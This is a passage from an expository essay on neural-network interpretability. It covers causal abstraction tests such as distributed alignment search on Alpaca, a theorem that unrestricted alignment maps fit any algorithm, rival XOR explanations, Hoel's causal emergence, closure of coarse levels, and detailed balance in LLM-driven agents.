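In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed that manual search and applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights trained to follow instructions. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns k along with the rotation. It starts with a soft boundary between the coordinates to swap and those to leave, and gradually sharpens it. Each token's activations at a given layer form a list of 4,096 numbers, so the rotation is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million adjustable numbers.

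The task was to say "yes" only if a price fell between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and otherwise "no". Alpaca got 85% right. The researchers kept the gap between the limits from $2.50 to $7.50 because the model made too many errors outside that range. They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- *Left boundary* has one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit.
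- *Left and right boundary* adds a second variable for whether the price is below the upper limit.
- *Mid-point distance* finds the middle of the range and checks whether the price is close enough to it.
- *Bracket identity* carries the two limits along as a single unit and compares the price with them at the end.

These algorithms imply different results for swaps. Suppose the base prompt has a price of $3.50 and limits of $1.30 and $8.55, and the source prompt has a price of $5.00 and limits of $4.00 and $9.00. Both prices are above their lower limits, so swapping the left-boundary variable should leave the answer at "yes". Swapping the whole bracket should change it to "no", because $3.50 is not between $4.00 and $9.00.

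The researchers searched 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers and the token positions from the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best score for each algorithm, with the approximate score from a random rotation for comparison.

| Algorithm | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
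| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Picking the best of many layers, positions and training runs inflates all four scores, but it can't easily explain why two algorithms score about 40 points above the random rotation and the other two only about 10. The first successful algorithm is a less detailed version of the second, so the two are compatible. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a network can have several correct high-level descriptions.

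The alignments also worked in new conditions. A rotation learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 on limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The best scores were 0.83 when irrelevant text was added before the instruction or when the model was asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", close to the model's own accuracy of 0.84 in those conditions. With the new answer words, the alignment got worse mainly in the top layers at the last token, which is consistent with the network first deciding whether the price is in range and then picking the word.

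On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the best score for *left and right boundary* was still 0.71. The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. But the score is well below 0.86, and neither boundary algorithm can explain why Alpaca got these prompts wrong, because both always give the right answer.

As a control, the researchers ran the search on a network of the same design with random, untrained weights, which could not do the task. Some alignments still reached 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. These scores fell to zero in the checks with new conditions, which showed that the matches were accidental. But the researchers expect very large models to be more prone to such matches, and critics argue that the test is too easy to pass if the alignment map is flexible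 enough.

### Benchmarks and newer studies

Alpaca is small and old by current standards, and the price task has only two answers. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for methods of explaining networks, tries to make results from different methods comparable. In its track for locating causal variables, entrants submit a place in the network and a function that turns the activations there into features, and the benchmark performs the swaps.

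One of its examples pairs the base input "17+25=" with the source input "30+47=". Suppose the variable is the ten carried from the units column. The base has a carry, because 7 + 5 = 12, and the source has none. Replacing the base's value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32, which is not the correct answer to either sum. A correct prediction here is better evidence than one in a yes-or-no task, where the network has an even chance of matching the prediction by accident.

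*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on this benchmark, in which methods that used non-linear functions in training brought substantial improvements. These gains may come from structure that DAS overlooked, since Wu and colleagues had warned that a search based on rotations could miss variables that a network stores in a strongly non-linear way. They may also come from the map's extra flexibility, since a more flexible map fits more easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that, under DAS, a well-fitting map counts as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

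In 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild* applied causal abstraction to Llama, a family of open models, and concluded that it uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If so, Llama would find the month six months after August by first computing 8 + 6 = 14, then mapping 14 to February. The 14 appears in neither the question nor the answer, so someone reading only the text would have no reason to suspect this step.

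### Where the theory puts chance

None of these tests uses the sampler. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave probability out of their causal models because a network's computation is deterministic. The only probabilities in their accuracy score concern which swaps the researcher tries.

Earlier versions of the theory do allow for chance. In the models of Rubenstein and colleagues, each variable depends on other variables and on an outside variable, or noise variable, whose value the model does not explain. The noise variables have a probability distribution, and their values determine all the other variables. The Gumbel noise in the previous section is a noise variable of this kind.

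When chance is involved, an intervention produces a distribution of outcomes instead of a single one. Rubenstein and colleagues require the routes through the network and through the high-level model to give the same distribution for every allowed intervention. In the refund example, the assistant has a 73% probability of approving the request if the return-window variable is set to "inside" and a 12% probability if it is set to "outside". A high-level model with just those two probabilities meets the requirement exactly for that request, even though it can't predict any single verdict, because each verdict is partly due to chance.

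Beckers and Halpern object that matching distributions can be too easy. In their extreme case, two unrelated models allow no interventions and have all their outside variables fixed at one setting. Each counts as an exact transformation of the other because there is only one outcome to match. They propose requiring a match for each setting of the low-level outside variables, not only in distribution. Each such setting must correspond to a high-level setting for which intervening and then translating to the high level gives the same result as translating first and then intervening.

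The refund assistant can meet this condition too. If the software draws a single number between 0 and 1, the high-level model needs only one outside variable with three values: "always approve" for draws below 0.12, "follow the window" for draws from 0.12 to 0.73, and "always deny" for the rest. Given that variable's value, the model predicts every verdict correctly. Unlike the comparison of distributions, this version requires knowing how the sampler works.

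The case-by-case condition fails if two internal states both count as "inside" but lead to different verdicts on the same request with the same draw. This is hard to avoid in real networks. If one such state gives a 73% chance of approval and another gives 72%, about 1 draw in 100 falls between the two and produces different verdicts.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) therefore measures how far apart the two routes end up. The basic measure is the largest gap over all interventions and all settings of the outside variables. For probabilistic models, the gap is averaged over the outside settings, and the measure is the largest such average over all interventions. If a disagreement about the verdict counts as a gap of 1, the two states above are 0.01 apart on average.

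Different measures can rank the same two networks differently. Suppose one adding network's answer after a swap is always 1 too high, while another's is exactly right in 99% of swaps and off by 20 in the rest. The second does better on interchange intervention accuracy (0.99 against 0) and average gap (0.2 against 1), but worse on worst-case gap (20 against 1). Which abstraction is better depends on whether frequent small errors or rare large ones do more harm in practice.

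Beckers and colleagues also weight the possible low-level versions of an intervention by how likely each one is. A room could average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, but someone who sets the room to 70°F doesn't intend that. Interchange interventions deal with unlikely versions more crudely, by using only values that the network produced on some real input.

Geiger and colleagues treat all such scores as cases of one general measure of graded faithfulness, which has three parts: a rule for comparing two outcomes, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarise the results. For interchange intervention accuracy, the rule gives 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average. The distribution can differ between studies, so two studies that both report 0.9 may have tried quite different swaps.

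### What counts as a correct prediction

The shape-comparing network answers "true" if the logit for "true" is higher than the logit for "false". Studies that score language models by their most likely token also remove sampling noise, so if a swap fails for a pair of inputs, it would fail again for the same pair, apart from rounding effects.

Scoring only the most likely answer is a sensible way to study the computation, but it can mislead readers about what users receive. Suppose that after every swap the predicted answer's logit is 0.2 higher than that of the only alternative. The interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, yet at temperature 1 a user would get the predicted answer only 55% of the time. The accuracy would also be 100% if the gap were large enough to make the predicted answer nearly certain.

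DAS trains its rotation on the probability of the predicted answer, which is the information needed to tell these cases apart, but the final score records only a match or a mismatch. For one-token answers, researchers could also report the average probability of the predicted token, which requires no repeated sampling. *MIB* uses accuracy for every task in this track except one, working out who receives something in a sentence, which it scores using the logits.

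An average probability would still describe only one step of the computation, and the return-window variable may change while the refund assistant writes out its reasoning.

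## Whether such explanations are too easy to find

A high score on swaps is evidence for an explanation only if wrong explanations would score lower. Philosophers had already raised a similar worry about computers. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.

His argument depends on the freedom to choose the mapping. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, X and Y, and a rock is warming in the sun. The rock's exact physical state is different every minute, going from r₁ to r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define X as "r₁ or r₃" and Y as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through X, Y, X, Y, just as the automaton should. With a long enough list of states, the rock would also count as running the refund assistant on a particular request.

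Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that implementation also requires the right counterfactuals, meaning that the system would have followed the automaton's rules from a different state or with a different input. The list for the rock covers only what actually happened. If a cloud had kept the rock cool in the second minute, its state might not be on the list. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only a weaker claim than Putnam's, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite stretch of time. A trace is the sequence of states the automaton passes through in one run.

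Interchange interventions test counterfactuals directly, because the researcher puts the network into states that the input would not have produced. A rock would fail such a test. But passing it doesn't guarantee that only one explanation fits. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, leave it possible for one system to implement several complex automata at once. A researcher studying a neural network also still has to choose a mapping, called the alignment map, which can be as complicated as the researcher likes.

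### When the map does the work

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves the task. The proof covers every swap that uses states produced by real inputs, and it has five assumptions:

1. One could list all possible inputs one after another, as one can with texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
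3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it, without a tie.
4. The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables in its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. The researchers prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost surely holds for transformers (the type of network behind most language models) when their weights are still random. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can in practice produce nearly any token.

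The adding network from the previous section illustrates the proof. With base input (1, 2, 3) and source input (9, 5, 2), the answer after a swap should be 17 if the copied state carries a + b, or 8 if it carries b + c. With an unrestricted map, the researcher can get either answer.

The map first re-encodes the activations so that each coordinate identifies the complete input. After the swap, one coordinate identifies (9, 5, 2) and the others identify (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the researcher can choose which activations it maps back to. Under the a + b hypothesis the answer should be 17, so the researcher picks activations that make the remaining layers output 17. By the third assumption, such activations exist, and because slightly different activations give the same answer, there are enough for every mixture. Repeating this for all pairs of inputs gives a perfect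 score, but only because the researcher has built the algorithm's answers into the map.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used small neural networks that can run backwards, since a map must translate activations into coordinates and back. They first tested the maps on a three-layer network trained to over 99% accuracy on a version of the shape-matching task, with lists of numbers in place of shapes. With linear maps, the scores for two candidate algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer suggested where the network keeps its comparisons. Even before the network was trained, the most complex map reached over 80% in the best of five runs, on a task with only two possible answers.

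A third algorithm, which copies the first item and does all the comparing at the end, stayed near 50% with every map. The researchers' further experiments suggest their map was too small to use the information, which was present in the network. So while the theorem applies to any algorithm, a trained map of limited size may not fit every one.

They then tested small open language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Copying this variable's value from a sentence where the first person is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

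With a non-linear map, untrained models of every size scored 100%, a perfect match to an algorithm that solves the task, even though an untrained model can't solve it. A swap between identical sentences still gives the model's usual, mostly wrong answer, so the perfect score must come from pairs of different sentences, where the map can supply the right answer. Measuring a model's ordinary accuracy would reveal the problem here, but it would not reveal a wrong explanation of a model that does solve the task.

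### Two algorithms in one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without complicated maps. Suppose a network computes XOR, the logical operation whose output is 1 if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. One layer has two neurons that copy the inputs, so n₁ = A and n₂ = B, and the remaining layers output |n₁ − n₂|.

One algorithm, *compare late*, keeps A and B separate at this layer and compares them afterwards. To test it, the researcher copies n₁ from the source run. In another, *compare early*, this layer already carries a variable D, which is 1 if A and B differ, and the later layers only pass it on. To test this one, the researcher rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees, which gives the difference n₁ − n₂ and the sum n₁ + n₂ (up to scale). The researcher then copies the difference from the source run and rotates back.

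| Base (A, B) | Source (A, B) | Neurons and output after copying n₁ | Neurons and output after copying the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1), output 0 | (1.5, 0.5), output 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0), output 1 | (0, 0), output 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1), output 0 | (1, 0), output 1 |

The two edits give opposite outputs in every row, though in only 8 of the 16 pairs of base and source. In all 16, each edit gives the output that its own algorithm predicts, so both algorithms score 100%, and neither needs more than a linear map. The test can still rule out a candidate, since copying the sum never changes the output and so the sum can't carry D. Someone who could read the network's code might prefer *compare late*, because the network subtracts after this layer, whereas in the test of *compare early* the rotation does the subtraction.

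In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers to compute XOR and other logic gates, then tried to list every competing explanation that passed the usual tests.

In one search, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every correct answer when everything else is removed, and then for all the ways to label a circuit's neurons with logic gates that fit their activations. In the other, they started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry its intermediate steps, requiring a perfect score on every swap.

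In one network with three neurons in each hidden layer, they found 85 circuits, with an average of 536 labellings each. They also found 159 perfect placements for two candidate formulas. When they widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the formula search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

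Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. For one XOR network, the researchers tested 56 formulas, and four passed, with 12 placements in total. Two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in whether they label a neuron's high value "not both" or its low value "both". The other two are related in the same way, and both add a redundant step. So the four formulas amount to about two algorithms. The location of "A or B" is also ambiguous, because either of two neurons can carry it.

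Networks this small may be unrepresentative, so the researchers also trained a larger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its small final layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. However, training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model also has to use the same neurons for many tasks, which is some reason to expect fewer competing explanations for each behaviour, but language models are far too large for a full count.

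### Making the test harder to pass

Allowing only simple maps rules out the construction in the theorem's proof, and the Pythia results suggest that it also makes the score more informative. The largest model began to do the naming task at around training step 3,000. A complex map scored nearly 100% at every step, including before training, whereas the linear map's score followed the model's accuracy much more closely and came near 100% only at the end. As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient. Training seems to have made the variable easier to find, which the complex map's score alone would not have shown.

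But the restriction to linear maps needs its own justification. A linear map finds a variable only if the network stores it linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information in other ways. They admit that their preference for linear maps is an intuition they can't formalise. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may do part of the task. Simple maps also don't guarantee a unique explanation. The two XOR algorithms above need at most a rotation, and the formula search of Méloux and colleagues used individual neurons without rotation.

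Explanations can also be required to work on new inputs, but how demanding this is depends on how those inputs differ from the ones used to find the explanation. Sutter and colleagues' trained maps did well on new sentences, but scored low when the test sentences shared no names with the training sentences, which suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names. The alignments in Alpaca passed a better test of this kind by working on price limits outside the ones used to find them. The requirement can't help with the XOR networks, because two binary inputs have only four combinations and every explanation has already passed on all of them.

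An untrained network of the same design provides a baseline for how well the map can score by itself. If a map scores 100% before training, the same score afterwards is no evidence of learned structure. Reassuringly, the best alignment in the untrained version of Alpaca barely beat always giving the most common answer. The baseline has to use the same kind of map and the same amount of searching as the test on the trained network, since a more flexible map would raise both scores. Structure found in an untrained network can also be real. Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

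*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the question of which computation a system implements to prediction and generalisation. The map from the proof does badly by this standard, because it doesn't cover a new pair of inputs until someone works out the algorithm's output and adds it to the map. The two XOR algorithms do equally well, because each correctly predicts the result of every swap it describes. Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle such cases either, and ask why one should reject an entirely different account because it needs one more node.

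### Changing the output through an unused pathway

A swap can also have the predicted effect through a route that the network does not normally use, even with linear maps. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose that in the refund assistant, neuron p is 1 if the purchase falls inside the return window and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Neuron q affects the verdict but is 0 on every ordinary request. The assistant gets its information about the return window from elsewhere. A researcher copies the value along the direction made up of equal parts of p and q from a request inside the window, where (p, q) = (1, 0), to one outside it, where (p, q) = (0, 0). Both neurons in the second request become 0.5. Because q is now active, the verdict may change to "approve", as if the direction carried the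 return-window variable. Copying either neuron alone would have left the verdict unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues conclude only that swapping subspaces needs additional evidence. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and others replied that explanations from DAS are still useful for predicting and controlling the network's behaviour. Sutter and colleagues report that this side also argues that the illusions may come from particular evaluation methods and depend on the definition of causality. Both sides could accept that the swap in the refund example changes the verdict. But this doesn't show whether the assistant uses that direction when it handles ordinary requests, which is usually what someone explaining a decision wants to know.

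### No structure, or several descriptions

The theorem shows that a perfect score with an unrestricted map is no evidence that a network implements an algorithm, but it doesn't show that trained networks lack high-level causal structure. The experiments with restricted maps suggest that they have some, because training changed the scores of linear maps in Pythia, while a purely trivial test would have given the same result throughout.

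The counts from the small networks also show that the tests can reject explanations. In the printed XOR example, 52 of the 56 formulas failed, although all 56 give the right output for every input. If any description fitted equally well, all 56 would have passed.

The results do support the claim that several descriptions can fit the same network equally well, and that common tests may be unable to distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Some rivals are less troubling because they are the same algorithm with different labels, or because one is a less detailed version of the other, as with the boundary algorithms in Alpaca. *Compare early* and *compare late*, however, differ on when the comparison takes place, though each correctly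 predicts the effects of its own edits.

This ambiguity also doesn't support the view that decisions are only sampling noise. All the rival algorithms for XOR are deterministic, and the random draw that picks a token comes after the computation they describe. If flipping the return-window pattern makes approval much less likely, that effect remains whichever algorithm the researcher prefers. Showing that the assistant follows one particular algorithm requires much stronger evidence, including a search for other algorithms that would pass the same tests.

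## When a coarser description of a noisy system says more

The tests of causal abstraction check whether a high-level description matches a network. In 2013, Erik Hoel and his colleagues went further, arguing that a coarse description of a noisy system can carry more causal information than the detailed one it summarises. They called this causal emergence. If they are right, the random draws in a language model could be a reason to look for higher-level causes rather than to doubt that they exist.

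*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone who knew the state of every particle in the room could predict the reading. But while the room's temperature was necessary for that reading, the exact arrangement of particles wasn't, because many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

### Effective information in a system with four states

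Hoel's original measure, effective information, is how much a system's next state reveals about the state someone has just set it to. To calculate it, we set the system to each of its states with equal probability, let it take one step, and compare two uncertainties:

EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the state we set)

H is the entropy, Σ p log₂(1/p), measured in bits. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and log₂ n when n outcomes are equally likely.

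Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it jumps to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, and from state 4 it always stays at 4. If we set each state with probability 1/4, the chance that the next state is 1 is 3 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The same holds for 2 and 3, and state 4 also has a chance of 1/4. The next state's entropy is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone who knows that we set state 1, 2 or 3 still faces three equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, while setting state 4 leaves no uncertainty. So

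EI = 2 − (3/4 × 1.585 + 1/4 × 0) ≈ 0.81 bits.

Now group states 1, 2 and 3 into one broader state, A, and call state 4 B. Grouping detailed states like this is called coarse-graining. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If we set A and B with probability 1/2 each,

EI = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The coarse description has 0.19 bits more effective information because the random jumps all happen inside A and no longer count as uncertainty. Other groupings do much worse. Putting 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives only 0.08 bits. If every state led to all four with equal probability, the effective information would be zero under any grouping, so grouping states doesn't make pure noise appear structured.

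The same calculation works for one variable's effect on another. In the refund example, the chance of approval is 73% when the return-window variable is set to "inside" and 12% when it is set to "outside". If each setting is equally likely, the effective information is about 0.30 bits, out of a maximum of 1. At temperature 0.5, the chances become 88% and 2%, and the effective information rises to about 0.66 bits.

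### Where the extra information comes from

The most common objection is that the result depends on making the states equally probable. In the detailed description, states 1, 2 and 3 together have a probability of 3/4. In the coarse one, A has a probability of only 1/2. If A kept its 3/4, the coarse description would have

EI = 3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits,

and the gain would disappear. A general rule of information theory lies behind this: if the probabilities of the interventions stay the same, grouping states can't add information. Any gain in effective information therefore comes from changing those probabilities.

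One of Hoel's examples confirms this. Eight states form two groups of four, and the system jumps at random among the states in its current group. The groups are the same size, so giving each state equal probability also gives each group equal probability. The effective information is 1 bit at both levels. Hoel considers this a failure of the original measure, because the coarse description removes noise here too.

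He still defends equal probabilities at each level. If the weights had to carry over from the level below, he argues, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would mean weighting the switch's positions by the number of atoms involved. That is a good reason to treat "on" and "off" alike, but resetting the probabilities at each level also means that part of the extra information comes from our choice of interventions, not from the system alone.

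In his 2025 revision, Hoel tries to avoid the problem by using two other quantities, sufficiency and necessity. A cause's sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the system starts from one of the other possible causes. The score is the average sufficiency plus the average necessity, minus 1.

In the four-state system, state 1 leads to state 2 with a sufficiency of 1/3. The other three starting states lead to state 2 with an average probability of 2/9, so the necessity is 7/9. These figures are the same for every jump among the first three states, while for state 4 both are 1. Sufficiency therefore averages 0.50 and necessity 0.83, which gives a score of 0.33. For A and B both averages are 1, so the score is 1, whatever probabilities we give A and B. Hoel reports that such gains can appear even when the states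 at both levels are weighted by how often they actually occur.

The revised measure still scores the detailed description on predicting the exact next state, but the coarse description on predicting only that state's group. Anyone who knows the current detailed state can also predict the next group with certainty, so the coarse description adds no predictions to the detailed one.

Dewhurst (2020) concludes in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* that Hoel's argument supports only an epistemic form of causal emergence, which concerns our descriptions and knowledge of the system. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes his own verdict that an earlier essay by Hoel contained almost nothing the most orthodox reductionist would dispute, since everyone agrees that higher levels help with prediction and causal stories.

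Hoel accepts that the coarse level can be fully reducible to the detailed one, but argues that the gain in certainty about causes and effects is still real, and that predicting an outcome isn't the same as identifying its cause. He and his critics seem to agree about what the four-state system does, but disagree about whether a tighter relation between broader states should be called additional causation. That is partly a philosophical question about higher-level causes in general.

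Causal emergence in a language model can also depend on what we count as part of the system. Hoel notes that causal emergence vanishes if every state has one certain effect and no two states share an effect. If we include the random number generator's state, the next token is certain apart from numerical nondeterminism, so the sampler no longer adds noise that a coarser description could remove. Any gain would then have to come from different internal states that lead to the same output.

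The revised method also has practical limits. It follows one chosen sequence of groupings from the most detailed level to a coarser one and measures the gain at each step, but other sequences may exist. Searching all groupings soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows, since four states allow 15 groupings and ten allow 115,975.

### When a level predicts its own future

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask whether a level is closed, rather than which level has the most causal information. A level is closed if one can predict and control it without knowing anything about the levels below. They take software as their model, since the result of the command c = a + b depends on the values of a and b, and not on the electrons in the transistors.

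A three-molecule version of one of their examples, a gas in two connected chambers, shows what closure involves. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability 1/2. The detailed description specifies which chamber each molecule is in, so it has eight possible states. The coarse one gives only the number of molecules on the left, from 0 to 3. If that number is 2, then no matter which two molecules are on the left, it falls to 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, rises to 3 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and otherwise stays the same.

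This level has informational closure, because its own past predicts its future as well as the full detail does. In symbols, with X for the detailed process, Z for the coarse one and I for the information that one thing gives about another,

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

The coarse description is also causally closed. The arrangement of the molecules affects later counts only through the current count, which the coarse description includes. Setting the count therefore gives as much control over later counts as placing each molecule individually.

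Computational closure concerns the simplest machine that reproduces each level's behaviour. Rosas and colleagues build this machine by treating all pasts that lead to the same predictions as one state. The machine for the molecules has eight states, and the one for the count has four. Merging the arrangements with equal counts turns the eight-state machine into the four-state one, so the coarse level carries out a self-contained part of the whole computation.

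A different coarse description of the same gas, which records only whether the left chamber is empty, fails. When the chamber isn't empty, the chance that it will be empty after the next step is 1/6 if it holds one molecule and zero if it holds two or three. Knowing the number of molecules therefore improves the forecast, so the level isn't closed.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. If the coarse description depends only on the system's present state, they also guarantee computational closure. The reverse fails for a device that tosses each coin one step before displaying the result. The displayed results look like ordinary coin tosses, and the simplest machine for them has a single state, which we can get by merging all the device's states. This coarse description is computationally closed, yet someone who looks inside the device can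 predict the next result perfectly. A language model's sampler is similar.

Truly independent noise passes all three tests. Neither its own past nor any other part of the system predicts it, so both sides of the equation are zero. Closure alone therefore can't distinguish a plan from a series of random draws. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by examining the machine. For pure noise, it has only one state, which means the level computes nothing.

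Hoel objects that closure shows only that a coarse description is valid, not that it adds anything causally. If a system has eight states and always stays in the one it starts in, any grouping of those states is closed, but the grouping removes no uncertainty. A level can therefore meet one theory's standard without meeting the other's.

Exact closure is also a demanding standard for a network. In the earlier refund example, two internal states both counted as "inside" but gave approval chances of 73% and 72%, so the coarse variable is not strictly closed. But knowing which of the two states occurred adds less than 0.0001 bits about the verdict, compared with 0.30 bits from the return-window variable. Measuring how far a variable is from closure would therefore be more informative than only testing whether it is exactly closed.

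Rosas and colleagues' closest example to a language model is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron switches on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the other neurons. The coarse description gives the similarity between the network's current activity and each stored pattern. These similarities fix every neuron's probabilities for the next step, so the coarse level is closed even though the neurons are noisy. But a formula sets this network's weights to store the patterns, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces closed levels. The researchers also acknowledge that building the machines for large systems is difficult, and that closure guarantees control only if we observe the whole system.

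### Looking for such laws in language models

No one seems to have published a measurement of effective information or closure in a trained language model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that almost all discussions of emergence in these models overlook the idea of a coarse theory that works without reference to the lower level. Researchers have used trained networks to find causal emergence in data from other systems, as in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023), but that work doesn't measure causal emergence in the networks themselves.

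One obstacle is the number of states. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token texts, and if all longer texts were made equally likely, the model would be tested almost entirely on gibberish. A researcher would first have to choose broader states, for example by grouping sampled answers by meaning.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, do use broader states but measure something else. Their agents are programs that give a language model the current state, such as a word or a formula, and take the next state from its answer. The researchers ignore the wording and any reasoning in between, and estimate the probability of each transition from many runs.

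They test for detailed balance, a property of physical systems in equilibrium. It means that every state f has a number V(f), its potential, such that

log [P(f → g) / P(g → f)] = V(f) − V(g).

A move to a lower potential is then more likely than the reverse move. The condition rules out any net circulation around a loop. If A → B is twice as likely as B → A, and B → C is three times as likely as C → B, then A → C must be six times as likely as C → A. So when the condition holds, one number per state determines the relative odds of every pair of opposite moves.

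In the main task, the model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26), such as WIZARDS, and had to supply another, such as BUZZY. Each of three models did this 20,000 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 and GPT-5 Nano 645. The researchers also started runs from 100 different words or letter strings and let each continue for ten steps. The destination was highly predictable even though the individual answers were randomly sampled. Claude reached ATTITUDE in 89 runs and Gemini in 99.

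Claude's results can't test detailed balance properly. The words with moves in both directions connect only to ATTITUDE, so there are no loops to check and some set of potentials will always fit. GPT-5 Nano produced 140 loops of three words, and Song and colleagues report that the forward and backward probabilities matched to within measurement error.

A second agent used several models to write formulas that fit a dataset. It made 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. The researchers estimated the potentials by finding the values that best ordered the observed moves from high to low. Then, for pairs of states with moves in both directions, they measured the correlation between the two sides of the equation above.

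They compared each correlation with two artificial ones. For the first, they kept the number of moves from each state but scrambled the destinations. For the second, they simulated moves that obeyed detailed balance exactly.

| Agent | Pairs | Measured correlation | Scrambled | Exact balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting, several models | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
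| Five-letter words in S, Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers with digits adding up to 15, Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words with a sum divisible by 10, Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Meaningless number strings, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Meaningless number strings, Qwen2.5 models | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the model was given a random string of integers and predicted the next integer, which seeded another random string. The lower correlations in these rows suggest that the pattern depends on states that are meaningful to the model. But two of the high correlations come from just 15 and 7 pairs, and the Qwen task with the most data had a correlation of only 0.58. For the formula agent, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.82 when the researchers kept only the 615 best-sampled pairs. The paper's first abstract, shown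 in an early listing, said that they "statistically discover" detailed balance, but the revised version reports only evidence of a tendency towards it.

The selection of pairs may also make the result look stronger than it is. These correlations leave out pairs with moves in only one direction, which are the clearest sign of imbalance. The GPT-5 Nano word task had 8,805 of these one-way pairs, compared with the 329 pairs in the table. Most of the one-way moves occurred just once, so the reverse move may have been too rare to appear. The researchers checked that the one-way pairs were roughly compatible with the potentials, but this is weaker evidence than measuring both directions.

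For the formula agent, the best rule found for calculating a formula's potential from its structure had 49 adjustable parameters. It gave the new formula a lower potential in about 70% of the 9,769 most probable transitions. Low-potential formulas didn't necessarily fit the data better, so the potential seems to reflect what the models tend to write rather than how good the answer is.

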